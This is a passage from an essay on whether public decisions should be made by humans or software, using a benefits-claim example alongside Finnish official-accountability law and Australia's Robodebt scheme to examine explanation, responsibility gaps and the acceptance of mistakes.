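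Cox thinks the problem is general, though the coin makes the example look odd. Judges who break the tie by asking which party can better afford the loss would also have to hide how they decided, and so would many judges who lean towards one theory without being sure. The problem also arises in easy cases. When all the plausible theories agree, the opinion does not reveal which one the judge follows, and the difference shows only in a later, harder case. Judges thus fail to give the aligned explanation that critics demand of machines. Cox notes that Vredenburgh excuses human decision-makers from giving their real reasons because nobody can force them to.

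The reply is strong against anyone who thinks that human judges routinely disclose what moved them, but it has limits. Judge Mann's legal reasoning narrowed his choice to two defensible rulings before he took out the coin, whereas snow has nothing to do with being a husky. His silence is also rational only because, under both theories, the case has one right answer. An official with discretion lacks that reason for silence. If the law allows the city either to pay Ms Laine or to refuse her, a caseworker can write "this was a borderline case, and I gave you the benefit of the doubt" without contradicting herself.

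### An official who answers for the decision

Tasioulas has another argument that does not depend on accuracy. He deliberately uses a definition of the rule of law that favours machines, limiting it to formal requirements, such as that laws be public, clear and stable, and that officials act in line with them. Software should do well on the last requirement. One study of the US asylum system found that one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, although the system had assigned the cases at random. Software that gave the same answer to the same application would eliminate such differences.

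His argument concerns what happens between the person who decides and the person who receives the decision. The rule of law matters chiefly because it respects people's ability to think about what to do and to plan around known rules. A judge shows this respect by committing herself to the law, using it to reach a view on the case, and standing behind that view. A machine cannot commit itself to anything, so its decision lacks something of value even if the result is correct.

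Tasioulas compares the two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor hurries from patient to patient and prescribes by trial and error, without explaining anything. The free doctor talks with patients, learns from them and treats them only once they agree. Both may prescribe the right medicine. In a courtroom, a citizen who used the law to decide how to act meets a judge who uses the same law to assess her actions, and each can respond to the other's reasons. Tasioulas thinks this exchange explains why people want their day in court even when they expect to lose. Mandeep Dhami, a psychologist who works with offenders, reports that they prefer a human judge to an algorithm even when they know the human may make more errors.

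Tasioulas accepts that people already answer for machines, because somebody designed the system and somebody decided to use it, but thinks this is a different kind of responsibility. The designer answers to everyone affected for how the system works in general, while a judge answers to one person for one decision. Ms Laine could ask the designer why the form had no hardship box, but not why her son's medicine did not count, because the designer has never considered it.

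A more damaging reply to Tasioulas is that he compares ideal judges with actual machines. Critics use the term naïve human exceptionalism for the underlying habit of assuming, usually without argument, that human officials are superior. The charge is fair against anyone who counts a machine's errors but not those of the officials it would replace, or who demands explanations from software but not from staff. Tasioulas does at least give an argument. He says that human judges often fall short, but they can explain themselves and answer for their decisions, so people can reasonably hope that they will.

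That answer is good for courts, where a judge hears both sides and signs a reasoned judgment, but less convincing for a benefits office. The caseworker who approved Ms Laine's refusal in a batch of two hundred could in principle have considered and committed to the decision, but the office had arranged her work so that she could not. If the value lies in a person's considered commitment, the caseworker's name on the letter adds very little, and the city has to give her time, information and the power to grant the benefit.

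Tasioulas does not claim that answerability always outweighs better results, and he would decide the question separately for each area of law. His argument also assumes that machines cannot weigh their own ends and commit themselves to them, which he thinks is true of both present systems and the more general ones that researchers expect. A machine that could do this might defeat the argument, but greater accuracy alone would not.

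### Freedom from the official's will

When officials use personal judgement, people may have to beg for a favourable decision. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that replacing officials' discretion with automated processes can make people freer and more equal. They draw on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which defines freedom as not being at the mercy of someone else's will. A slave with a kind master suffers no interference, but she is unfree because her comfort depends on his kindness.

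From this, Sparks and Jayaram argue against human discretion. People are unfree to the extent that they depend on another person's uncontrolled will. An official with discretion has such a will, even if she uses it well. A program has no will, so automation removes a source of unfreedom. In the United States, for example, the police may search someone on "reasonable suspicion", and courts often defer to the officer because the phrase is vague. Sparks and Jayaram think that the person searched is to some extent under the officer's power, even if voters chose the rule and can contest its use. The philosopher Philip Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and drivers don't have to show deference to a speed camera.

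Their argument about equality is similar. Officials who interpret the rules have a power over citizens that citizens do not have over them. A program does not create this problem, just as laws made by earlier generations do not, because nobody is socially inferior to a program or to the dead.

In reply to the objection that software carries out its designer's will, Sparks and Jayaram argue that general rules fixed in advance leave people less exposed to another person's will than a fresh choice in every case, because people can learn the rules and plan around them. They add that elected representatives, or those they authorise, must introduce the system, that citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and that it must consider only factors everyone could accept as relevant. A bank's secret loan algorithm would fail these conditions, and so would Ms Laine's application form, since no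 councillor approved leaving out the box.

Some philosophers also object that rules can dominate people without anyone's will being involved. A caste system degrades its lowest members even if every official applies it impartially. Automating such a system would remove the officials' whims but leave the degradation in place.

Sparks and Jayaram think their own account leaves something out. Most people would feel uneasy about a machine sending them to prison, even if the sentence were just. They trace this unease to the loss of an official whom people can blame and who will feel the blame. Having such an official is one form of what political theorists call role-reversibility. People can criticise a program, but it makes no sense to resent one. They can blame its designer, but she is further away and can often say that she did not foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how much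 this matters. They think a marriage in which both partners had an equal say but never resented or reproached each other would lack something essential, but they add that society is not a marriage.

Their argument concerns how much discretion the law should contain, but it also leaves out that the council has already answered that question by including the hardship clause. Software that ignored the clause would free Ms Laine from the caseworker's will by taking away her only chance of being paid. If the software applied the clause instead, the caseworker's power would move to whoever defined hardship, as happened with the Dutch student grants, although that power might be easier to control in one place than spread among fifty caseworkers.

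### A better decision, and who knows what is better

Huq examines a few remaining grounds for a right to a human decision. Some people value taking part in a decision for its own sake, but in mass systems a hearing often means that a powerful stranger spends a few minutes reviewing and ranking a person's failings. An impersonal assessment by a machine may be less humiliating. Some people hope for mercy, but by definition nobody has a right to it. Human officials also slow the state down and keep the law open to change. Both effects can be valuable, but a legislature can achieve them in other ways. Huq concludes that no ground supports a general right.

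He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet normal industry standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, although he leaves the details for later work. On this view, the important question about Catherine Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed. Every system, including criminal trials, makes some errors, and one error does not show that the state has wronged anyone.

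Coglianese goes further in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), arguing that people have a claim to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. In his view, if machines decide better in the ways that matter, there can hardly be a right to something worse. He expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. As evidence that people do not always want a human involved, he cites eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, whose users are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Some applicants for benefits wait years for an official to decide, and many of them might also prefer a machine.

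The argument also assumes agreement on what a good outcome would be, which both sides largely have in the eBay example of a parcel that has not arrived. Cox objects that in many legal cases nobody knows what "better" means, and that this normative uncertainty undermines the case for machines as well as the case for humans. Before a machine can apply the law, its makers usually have to give it an objective. If they are unsure which objective is right, they pick the one that seems most plausible and build it in.

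Normative uncertainty differs from political disagreement, because one person alone can be uncertain. It also differs from the difficulty of giving a machine the right instructions, because someone with normative uncertainty does not know what to ask for. Cox illustrates the difficulty of giving instructions with a children's television programme in which children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the bin. The children knew what they wanted but expressed it badly.

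Cox shows that following only the most plausible theory can be irrational. Suppose an automated judge follows a theory its makers think is 51 per cent likely to be correct. In some case, that theory permits a ruling for either side, while the rival theory, at 49 per cent, requires a ruling for the plaintiff. A judge who considered both theories would find for the plaintiff, because that ruling is acceptable whichever theory is correct. The machine may find for the defendant, which carries a 49 per cent risk of error for no benefit.

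The other mistake is to ignore the stakes. Suppose the makers are 90 per cent confident in the theory they built in. Under that theory, the defendant should win, but a ruling for the plaintiff would be only a minor mistake. Under the rival theory, a ruling for the defendant would be a disaster. A careful judge might well rule for the plaintiff, accepting a probable small mistake to avoid a possible disaster. A machine that contains only the makers' preferred theory cannot take the possible disaster into account.

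Cox says that some engineers are trying to program the uncertainty too, but that this is hard because rival theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale, or on any scale. There is no agreed way to convert a violation of someone's rights into units of welfare. Machines might still help judges think through such questions. The objection is therefore aimed at machines with a single built-in objective, and a system that could consider several readings of a law would partly escape it. The objection also applies to people, since a manager who orders her staff to treat only eviction as hardship has fixed the objective in advance as firmly as a programmer would.

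For this reason, Cox thinks that choosing between humans and machines is partly about whether to settle a doubtful question once, in advance, for thousands of cases or again in each one. Self-driving cars probably need a rule in advance, because there is no time to deliberate before a crash. But part of the purpose of courts may be to work through hard cases. Coglianese's test is of little help here because it compares two ways of reaching a known goal, and in a hard case the court still has to work out what the goal is.

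### The hardship clause

The strongest argument for using software is that officials are unlikely to apply the clause consistently. Nothing suggests that fifty caseworkers would agree about special hardship any more than asylum judges agree about asylum. Ms Laine's rent would depend on which caseworker handled her file and perhaps on how well she wrote her letter. Software could ask every applicant about medical costs and treat equal costs equally. It would also reach tenants who have never heard of the clause, which no right of appeal can do.

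The strongest argument for requiring a human to apply the law combines Cox with Tasioulas. Suppose the city's lawyers are 90 per cent sure that "special hardship" covers only emergencies such as eviction, and give a 10 per cent chance to a broader reading that includes regular medical costs. Paying Ms Laine would be a small mistake if the narrow reading is right, say 1 unit of harm. Refusing her would be a grave mistake if the broad reading is right, say 20 units, because she may lose her home.

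| | Narrow reading is right (90%) | Broad reading is right (10%) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Ms Laine | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Refuse Ms Laine | 0 | 20 | 2.0 |

The city should pay her, although it thinks she probably does not qualify. Mr Berg has the same income and medical costs but also has savings. Refusing him would still be a mistake on the broad reading, but a milder one, say 5 units. The expected harm of refusing him is 0.5, which is less than the 0.9 for paying him, so the city should refuse. The right decisions differ even though both tenants qualify on the broad reading and neither qualifies on the narrow one. Software that contained only the narrow reading would refuse both without checking their savings.

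A program could do this arithmetic, but it could not establish that losing a home is twenty times as bad as a wrong payment, or that the two readings can be compared on one scale at all. Someone has to judge that, and Tasioulas's argument gives a reason why it should be someone Ms Laine can question about her own case. Even Huq wrote in 2020 that machines were not suited to decisions with an ethical component, which the hardship clause plainly has. Cox doubts that Huq's exception is safe if it rests on what machines could not do in 2020, since language models can now write passable legal opinions. However well a model writes, somebody still needs to answer to Ms Laine.

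There is therefore a good case for having a human apply the hardship clause, but a weak one for the income limit, where the city gains little from having an official compare 1,560 with 1,500. The case also depends on the official reading about the medicine, having the authority to pay and having to explain a refusal. If the city can offer only a caseworker with a few seconds for each file, Ms Laine would be better off with software that included a question about her son.

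## How responsibility is assigned to a person, and how it gets lost

Ms Laine can question somebody about the refusal she received only if the city can tell her who answers for it. A name at the bottom of the letter would be enough for that. But it is fair to blame the named person only if that person meets certain conditions, and automation can spread a decision over so many people that none of them meets those conditions.

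### When blame is fair

Aristotle excused people who acted in ignorance or under force, and most philosophers still make blame depend on knowledge and control. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza explained control as a capacity to respond to reasons. An official has this capacity if she can recognise good reasons for acting differently and would act on at least some of them.

Ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. A manager who orders her staff not to forward complaints cannot later plead that she never heard any.

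Suppose the designer of Ms Laine's form had never seen the hardship clause, because the office had sent him only the income table. The caseworker knew the clause and had the power to pay, but did not know about the medicine. The head of the office could have changed the form, but the vendor had assured her that it matched the rules. The software could not respond to any reason its designer had left out. Together, these people had all the knowledge and control needed to pay Ms Laine, but none of them had enough of both.

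### How blame disappears or finds the wrong person

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government policy, he argued, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson opposed automatically blaming the person at the top or the whole group. He wanted to judge each official by her own part, and he did not excuse her because others had helped or because someone else would have done the same. By his standard, the designer and the head of the office are both somewhat at fault, the designer for not asking whether the income table was complete and the head for not testing the form.

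In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for a different problem, which would arise even if one person had built and operated a machine alone. A machine that keeps learning while in use can change its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that they lack the control that blame requires. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

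The program that compares Ms Laine's income with 1,500 euros creates no such gap, because people wrote every step. The city's fraud model might create one if, for example, it began to flag tenants who pay their rent in cash, a rule nobody chose. Still, whoever decided to suspend payments based on scores that nobody could predict may deserve blame for taking that risk, even if they could not have foreseen the particular error. Matthias's gap therefore covers only the harm that remains after people have tested a system properly and used it with care.

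Sometimes people blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made mistakes, but blaming them alone hides the decisions that put them in that position. A city that disciplined the caseworker for approving Ms Laine's refusal in a batch of two hundred would be using the caseworker as a moral crumple zone.

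In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the British economist and writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which the people affected by a decision cannot reach anyone with the power to change it. When an airline cancels a flight, passengers shout at the gate employee, who did not make the policy and cannot depart from it. The managers who made it never hear the complaints. This can happen without a computer, as long as staff have to follow a rule and have no way to pass objections upwards. An accountability sink does damage even when nobody deserves blame, because the organisation does not learn that its policy is harming people.

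### Chains of people who can be punished

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI need not cause such losses of responsibility. They start from Weber's picture of bureaucracy, which they describe as a chain of people who answer to one another and, at the top, to elected politicians. Officials give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions, and in return they carry little blame for what they do under the rules. The blame passes up the chain to the politicians, whom voters can remove.

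The chain works only if each person in it has something to lose. Officials want to keep their rank, income and liberty, so the threat of losing them gives officials a reason to do their duty. Schmitz and Bryson think this requirement disqualifies software as a link in the chain. Engineers can easily build a system that responds to incentives, but they can just as easily change it so that it stops responding, or delete its memory of a penalty. This argument does not rely on the claim that software has no feelings, which Schmitz and Bryson consider hard to test. Some philosophers have proposed disciplining a misbehaving program by modifying or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this no more holds the program responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

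Fining a company works, even though a company has no feelings either, because its owners and managers lose money. A fine on an AI system would likewise work only if its owner lost money, so the court might as well fine the owner.

Schmitz and Bryson define an "ethics sink" as a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they wrongly treat something as a moral agent. Suppose the city calls its benefits software Anna and has it write to tenants in the first person. Tenants who lose their benefit are angry with Anna. After a scandal, the city announces that it has dismissed Anna, and the public may feel that somebody has been punished for the mistake. People could make the same error about Diella, Albania's virtual minister. Schmitz and Bryson insist that ethics sinks come from choices about how to design the software and the office that uses it, so a public body that ends up with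 one has been negligent.

The first of three proposed rules is to keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. The word "just" is meant to prevent moral crumple zones by requiring that the person held accountable had real freedom to decide as well as something to lose.

Under the second rule, people must be able to check that the system works correctly, but they do not need to understand its inner workings. If a model marks where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether the model is right, much as a manager can judge an employee's work without knowing how the employee's brain works.

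The third rule is to use AI only where it harms neither of the two aims of a bureaucracy. One aim is to carry out the legislature's will faithfully. The other is what Schmitz and Bryson call stewardship, which means keeping the state stable and capable over the long term. Officials with different moral outlooks help with stewardship because some of them will question an instruction or report wrongdoing that others would let pass. A government that replaces many officials with one AI system may carry out the law more quickly, but it will have fewer people who might refuse an abusive order.

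Penalties have a drawback that the three rules do not address. Safety researchers, including Sidney Dekker, have argued that the threat of punishment makes people hide their mistakes, so that organisations stop learning from them. European aviation law therefore protects staff who report incidents, except for wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of obvious risks. If an office punished every error, it would be clear who was accountable, but staff might report very few errors.

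### Agents that take many steps

Schmitz and Bryson expect their framework to cover AI agents too. They think a person can always compare a bureaucracy's decisions with the laws it was given, because people can read both.

The comparison gets harder as the number of steps grows. Suppose an agent prepares each housing-benefit decision in 20 steps, one of which is writing to the tenant's employer. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all 20 right in about 82 per cent of cases (0.99 to the power of 20). In one of the other cases, it might take the income of a different Ms Laine from the tax register. The letter would look normal, so an official who read only the letter would miss the error. Repeating all 20 steps would reveal it, but then the city would save no work.

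Better models will reduce this problem but not remove it. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, about 2 per cent of files, or roughly 2,000 of the city's 100,000 claims, would still contain an error. Some steps have effects that no later check can undo. For example, once the agent has written to Ms Laine's employer, the employer knows she has applied for benefits.

The second rule is still useful as a limit on what an office may delegate. The agent would have to record each step and stop for approval before doing anything that affects a tenant or is hard to reverse. Somebody in the office would decide where it must stop, and she would answer for that choice. If she chose badly, she could deserve blame. But even if she chose sensibly and tested the agent thoroughly, it might do something nobody expected. In that case the framework can offer only accountability without blame, which means that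 she or the city would have to explain what happened and put it right. This leaves Matthias's gap open, though Ms Laine may care more about getting her money than about whether anyone was at fault.

### Official accountability in Finland

Finland has gone further than most countries in trying to keep a person answerable for what an automated system decides. Section 118 of its constitution makes civil servants personally accountable for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone who suffers a loss or a violation of their rights through an unlawful act can demand that the state prosecute the official, and can claim damages. *Virkavastuu julkishallinnon muuttuvassa toimintaympäristössä* (Mäntylä, Karjalainen et al., 2022), a study for the Finnish government, describes three forms of this accountability: criminal liability, liability for damages and administrative proceedings. Its ultimate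 purpose, according to the study, is to strengthen people's trust in the administration. In the Finnish tradition, there has to be a responsible civil servant behind each decision, as Ahonen and Erkkilä explain in *Transparency in algorithmic decision-making*.

Automation removed that civil servant. *Regulating Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Hirvonen, 2022) recounts how Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected twice when the government proposed to let the Immigration Service make automated decisions. One version of the plan would have made the agency's head personally liable for every automated decision. In 2019 the Committee dismissed this as artificial because the head would have had no real part in the decisions.

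Meanwhile taxpayers had complained about incorrect tax decisions, and the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin, had begun to investigate how the Tax Administration made them. On 20 November 2019 she found its automated procedure unlawful. A later statement from her office, Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia's *Lausunto* (2022), repeats her reasons. Relying on the Committee's view, she had concluded that the procedure had no precise legal basis that took proper account of good administration, legal protection and official accountability. The Tax Administration did have a "process owner", but its internal rules were too general to establish what that person was criminally liable for.

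One person at the top could not plausibly answer for each decision. The Tax Administration makes at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year. If the process owner spent all 1,600 hours of a working year reading them, she would have about 0.4 seconds for each.

The government introduced a general bill on automated decisions in September 2022, and the Committee (Grundlagsutskottet in Swedish) gave its opinion, *Utlåtande GrUU 81/2022 rd*, in January 2023. The opinion accepted the bill's aims but repeated that automation must not make the constitutional rules on official accountability meaningless. It found the part of the bill on information management too unclear about who would answer for what. It added that obscure rules could also harm the legal protection of civil servants, who presumably need to know what they could be prosecuted for.

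Parliament then passed a clearer version, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), which took effect on 1 May 2023. Under this act, a human must write the rules the software applies. The authority must record who approved the documentation of those rules, and that person must check that it is lawful. The authority must also name one person responsible for quality before the system goes into use, and one who monitors the results and deals with errors afterwards. It must publish a "deployment decision" that states who decided to use the system. For at least five years, it must be able to show which rules settled an individual case and where a person took part. Public employees who are not civil servants face the same criminal liability as civil servants when they carry out these duties, except that a court cannot remove them from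 office.

One such decision, the KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), concerns the statements that Finnish employment authorities issue when someone starts or ends a search for work. These statements affect whether the person receives unemployment benefit. The document records that Matias Vainio, a head of unit, presented the matter and that Jaakko Westerlund, a director of department, approved it. The centre uses only fixed rules, in keeping with Finland's limit on automating decisions that need case-by-case judgement.

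Siivonen, in a study from the University of Lapland, explains that an official who cannot influence the outcome of an individual automated decision cannot be accountable for its lawfulness. The new legislation therefore makes these officials accountable for introducing and maintaining the system rather than for each statement. In Tasioulas's terms, their position is now closer to a designer's than to a judge's, so a jobseeker can identify only the person who approved the method as responsible.

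Whether that person is more than a legal fiction depends on the kind of mistake. If the rules themselves contradict the statute, the person who approved them was supposed to check them and could have refused to approve them. She meets the conditions for blame at least as well as a caseworker who misreads the law. Writing down her duties also makes it easier to hold her liable. The ombudsman's office, Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, observed that in some recent prosecutions of officials, courts could not necessarily hold anyone liable for breaking the law when no rules set out who was responsible for what.

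Other mistakes arise between systems. In 2015 the software of Finland's Social Insurance Institution failed to take a student's military service into account when calculating how long he had studied. The institution passed the result to the Tax Administration, whose software then denied him a tax deduction. He noticed only years later, and the institution corrected its decision in 2019 without explaining what had gone wrong. Each authority could say that its part of the process had followed the information it received or the rules it had written. The Nordic Council of Ministers (2024) points out that there may be no single person responsible for such a problem, and that Finnish law recognises neither joint official accountability nor the accountability of the administration as a whole. For mistakes of this kind, the named official is responsible in little more than name, although the injured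 person can still claim damages from the state.

The deployment decision is also of limited use to the people it affects. A jobseeker cannot appeal against it. She can only ask the authority to reconsider her statement, or appeal against the benefit decision that follows from that statement. The official who handles errors has to document them, knowing that the record may help a prosecutor convict her or a colleague. The new chapter does not give the official the protection that aviation staff have when they report incidents.

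### Robodebt

Finland's system depends on officials who act when they learn of an error. In Australia, officials received repeated warnings that the government was claiming debts unlawfully, and the practice continued for more than four years.

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office recorded their income for the whole year. Software compared the two figures. If they did not match, the welfare agency asked the person to explain the difference, often with payslips that were several years old. If she did not reply or could not find the payslips, the software divided her annual income evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

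For example, a woman might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. She claims benefits only while she has no work, and correctly reports earning nothing. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed A$500 each time she claimed. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she should have received A$200 less each fortnight. The agency would demand 13 times that amount, A$2,600, although she owes nothing.

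The average would have been correct for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight. It was wrong for people whose earnings varied, and people who move in and out of work are the ones who claim benefits for part of a year.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports that in 2017 the agency took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was linked to suicides.

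In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the law did not allow the government to calculate debts by averaging in this way. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that an average did not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the government did not appeal and kept averaging. In 2018 a law firm told the department in a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped only in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

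A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to summon witnesses, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister who took the proposal to Cabinet in 2015 and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. She found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. In her view, Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Morrison and Tudge rejected the findings against them.

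Deciding what should happen to anyone took much longer. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had already left. The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate them, essentially because it thought an investigation would add no value in the public interest, according to Robertson (2025) in *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*. Another reason was that the NACC had no power to impose sanctions, according to Curtis in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*.

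The NACC later changed its mind and announced in March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). One was Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, who intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*. The other was Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, who intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017, according to *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney.

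The NACC cleared Morrison, Campbell and two others of corrupt conduct and did not refer anyone for prosecution, as the welfare organisation ACOSS (2026) noted with dismay. It assessed whether they had been corrupt as its own act defines the word, so a person could be cleared and still have done her job badly. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading. This is the problem of many hands again, since the minister relied on his departments and some officials within them relied on what others told them.

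It has been easier for victims to get money than to see anyone punished. In the settlement that Justice Murphy approved in 2021, the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, as well as dropping or refunding the unlawful debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a further claim, and taxpayers are funding both settlements.

This happened even though the software was easy to understand and predict. It divided one number by another, and anyone with a calculator and payslips could have found the error. People had designed the calculation, ministers had approved it, and lawyers had told officials what was wrong with it. From the start, the system therefore met Schmitz and Bryson's requirement that humans be able to check it. On paper, there was also a chain of accountability, made up of people who could lose their careers. But the minister wanted the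 scheme and the government had counted the savings in its budget, so an official risked more by objecting than by keeping quiet.

The automation still made the damage much greater. Officials had previously examined mismatches themselves and often asked employers for the missing details, which limited how many cases they could handle. With the new system, the agency went from about 20,000 reviews a year to as many as 20,000 letters a week. The early letters did not give the review team's telephone number, so people had trouble reaching anyone who could correct the figures, which fits Davies's idea of an accountability sink.

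Finland's act requires the authority to correct an error without delay once somebody finds it, and to name the person responsible for dealing with it. Under such a rule in Australia in 2017, Carney's first decision would have gone to a named official with a duty to act on it. That official might also have kept quiet, but investigators would not have needed until 2026 to establish whose job it was to stop the scheme.

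## Solidarity and the acceptance of mistakes

Even an office that names a person to deal with every error will leave some mistakes uncorrected. If Ms Laine misses the deadline for an appeal, or loses her last possible appeal, the refusal is final even if it was wrong.

### Why the law lets some mistakes stand

A legal system cannot keep every decision open to review. People plan around decisions, and each review takes time away from applicants still waiting for a first answer. More reviews would not eliminate error either, because reviewers also make mistakes. Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1953 that the Court was infallible only because it was final.

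American legal scholars use the term "institutional settlement" for the question of when to accept an institution's decision as final. Morse (2020), in *When Robots Make Legal Mistakes*, applies it to automated systems. The law can leave a decision alone, and so treat it as lawful, or give somebody a way to challenge it. Whether a mistake becomes final therefore depends on whether anyone has both a reason and a right to challenge it. An applicant can appeal if benefits software wrongly refuses her, but if it wrongly pays her, she has no reason to object and usually nobody else has the right to. The opposite happens with commercial tax software, because the tax office will challenge a return that claims too many deductions but not one that claims too few.

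Morse predicts that agencies unable to explain their software's decisions will be tempted to make those decisions generous, because nobody challenges generous mistakes. She presents this as one incentive among several. In Australia, this incentive was too weak to stop Robodebt, which the government expected to save money.

An agency that can explain its software has another way to make a decision final, which is to show that it followed a sound process. A court may then accept a result it would not have reached itself. The Houston school district could not show this when it used a secret algorithm to rate teachers, partly by their pupils' test scores. Nobody could recalculate a teacher's score to look for errors, in part because a change to one teacher's data altered everyone else's results. In 2017 a federal court allowed the teachers' union to pursue its claim that the procedure was unfair.

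A good explanation can thus give a court a reason to stop looking for mistakes, but it doesn't give Ms Laine a reason to put up with one. She has to comply with a final decision in any case, but she may lack a reason to accept it, in the sense of living with the loss without lasting resentment towards the city.

### The argument from solidarity

Solidarity is a readiness to bear burdens or forgive failings because one sees others as sharing one's lot. The argument from solidarity starts from the fact that anyone who decides thousands of cases will make mistakes, some of which nobody will ever correct. Ms Laine's caseworker gets tired, misreads figures and depends on other people's decisions, just as Ms Laine does. If the caseworker makes a mistake, Ms Laine can recognise a failing she shares, which gives her a reason to bear the mistake or even forgive it. She has no such reason when software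 makes the same mistake, because the software does not share her lot.

Some philosophers defend unconditional forgiveness on similar grounds. They argue that people have reason to forgive one another because of the weakness they share, not because of anything admirable in the wrongdoer. Someone who thinks "there but for the grace of God go I" admits that she might have done something just as bad in other circumstances. Her admission does not excuse the wrongdoer, since she too would have been to blame.

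Many mistakes by officials, however, do not call for forgiveness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with a complete excuse are not culpable, so there is nothing to forgive. A caseworker who checked a smudged figure twice and still misread it deserves understanding. Ms Laine can forgive the caseworker only if she was at fault, for example because she approved the file without opening it. Even then, forgiveness would not cancel the arrears, just as the owner of a car can forgive the friend who dented it and still send her the repair bill.

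The argument makes separate claims about fallibility, regret and exposure to the same risks, and the claim about fallibility is the weakest. Software makes mistakes too, and many of them are mistakes by people. The designer who forgot the hardship box made a slip anyone might make, and Ms Laine could forgive the designer as readily as she could forgive a caseworker. A statistical model can also fail in ways no person would, and those failures are hard to identify with. But nobody would want a model built to misread figures like a tired clerk just so that its mistakes felt more familiar.

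The claim about regret is more plausible. An official can understand what she did to someone, feel bad about it and apologise. Frank Pasquale, a law professor writing for the review site Jotwell in 2019, pointed out that a programmer could make a robot look remorseful on its way to jail, but that this would only simulate an emotion.

How much the missing regret matters depends on what forgiveness is. Some philosophers think a wrongdoer has to earn it, normally through a remorseful apology, while others see it as a gift, and *Forgiveness* describes the two conceptions as startlingly different. If an apology is necessary, nobody can forgive a machine. If forgiveness is a gift, Ms Laine could forgive a caseworker who never apologised, but she would still need somebody who had done wrong. Beglin's (2021) doubts about unconditional forgiveness concern how the forgiver relates to the person she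 forgives, so they also assume a wrong between two people.

Ms Laine does have a grievance against the city. The city can admit the mistake, explain it, pay the arrears and add the missing box, which would also protect the next tenant. A single caseworker can do little of this, however sorry she is, and she may never find out that she made a mistake. Some people will find a department's apology hollow because a department can't feel remorse. But a caseworker might not have felt any either.

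### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) give the most developed defence of the claim about exposure in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They accept that humans may now catch disastrous errors that machines miss, but expect this reason for keeping humans involved to "wear thin" as technology improves. They look for a reason that would hold even if machines became better judges than people.

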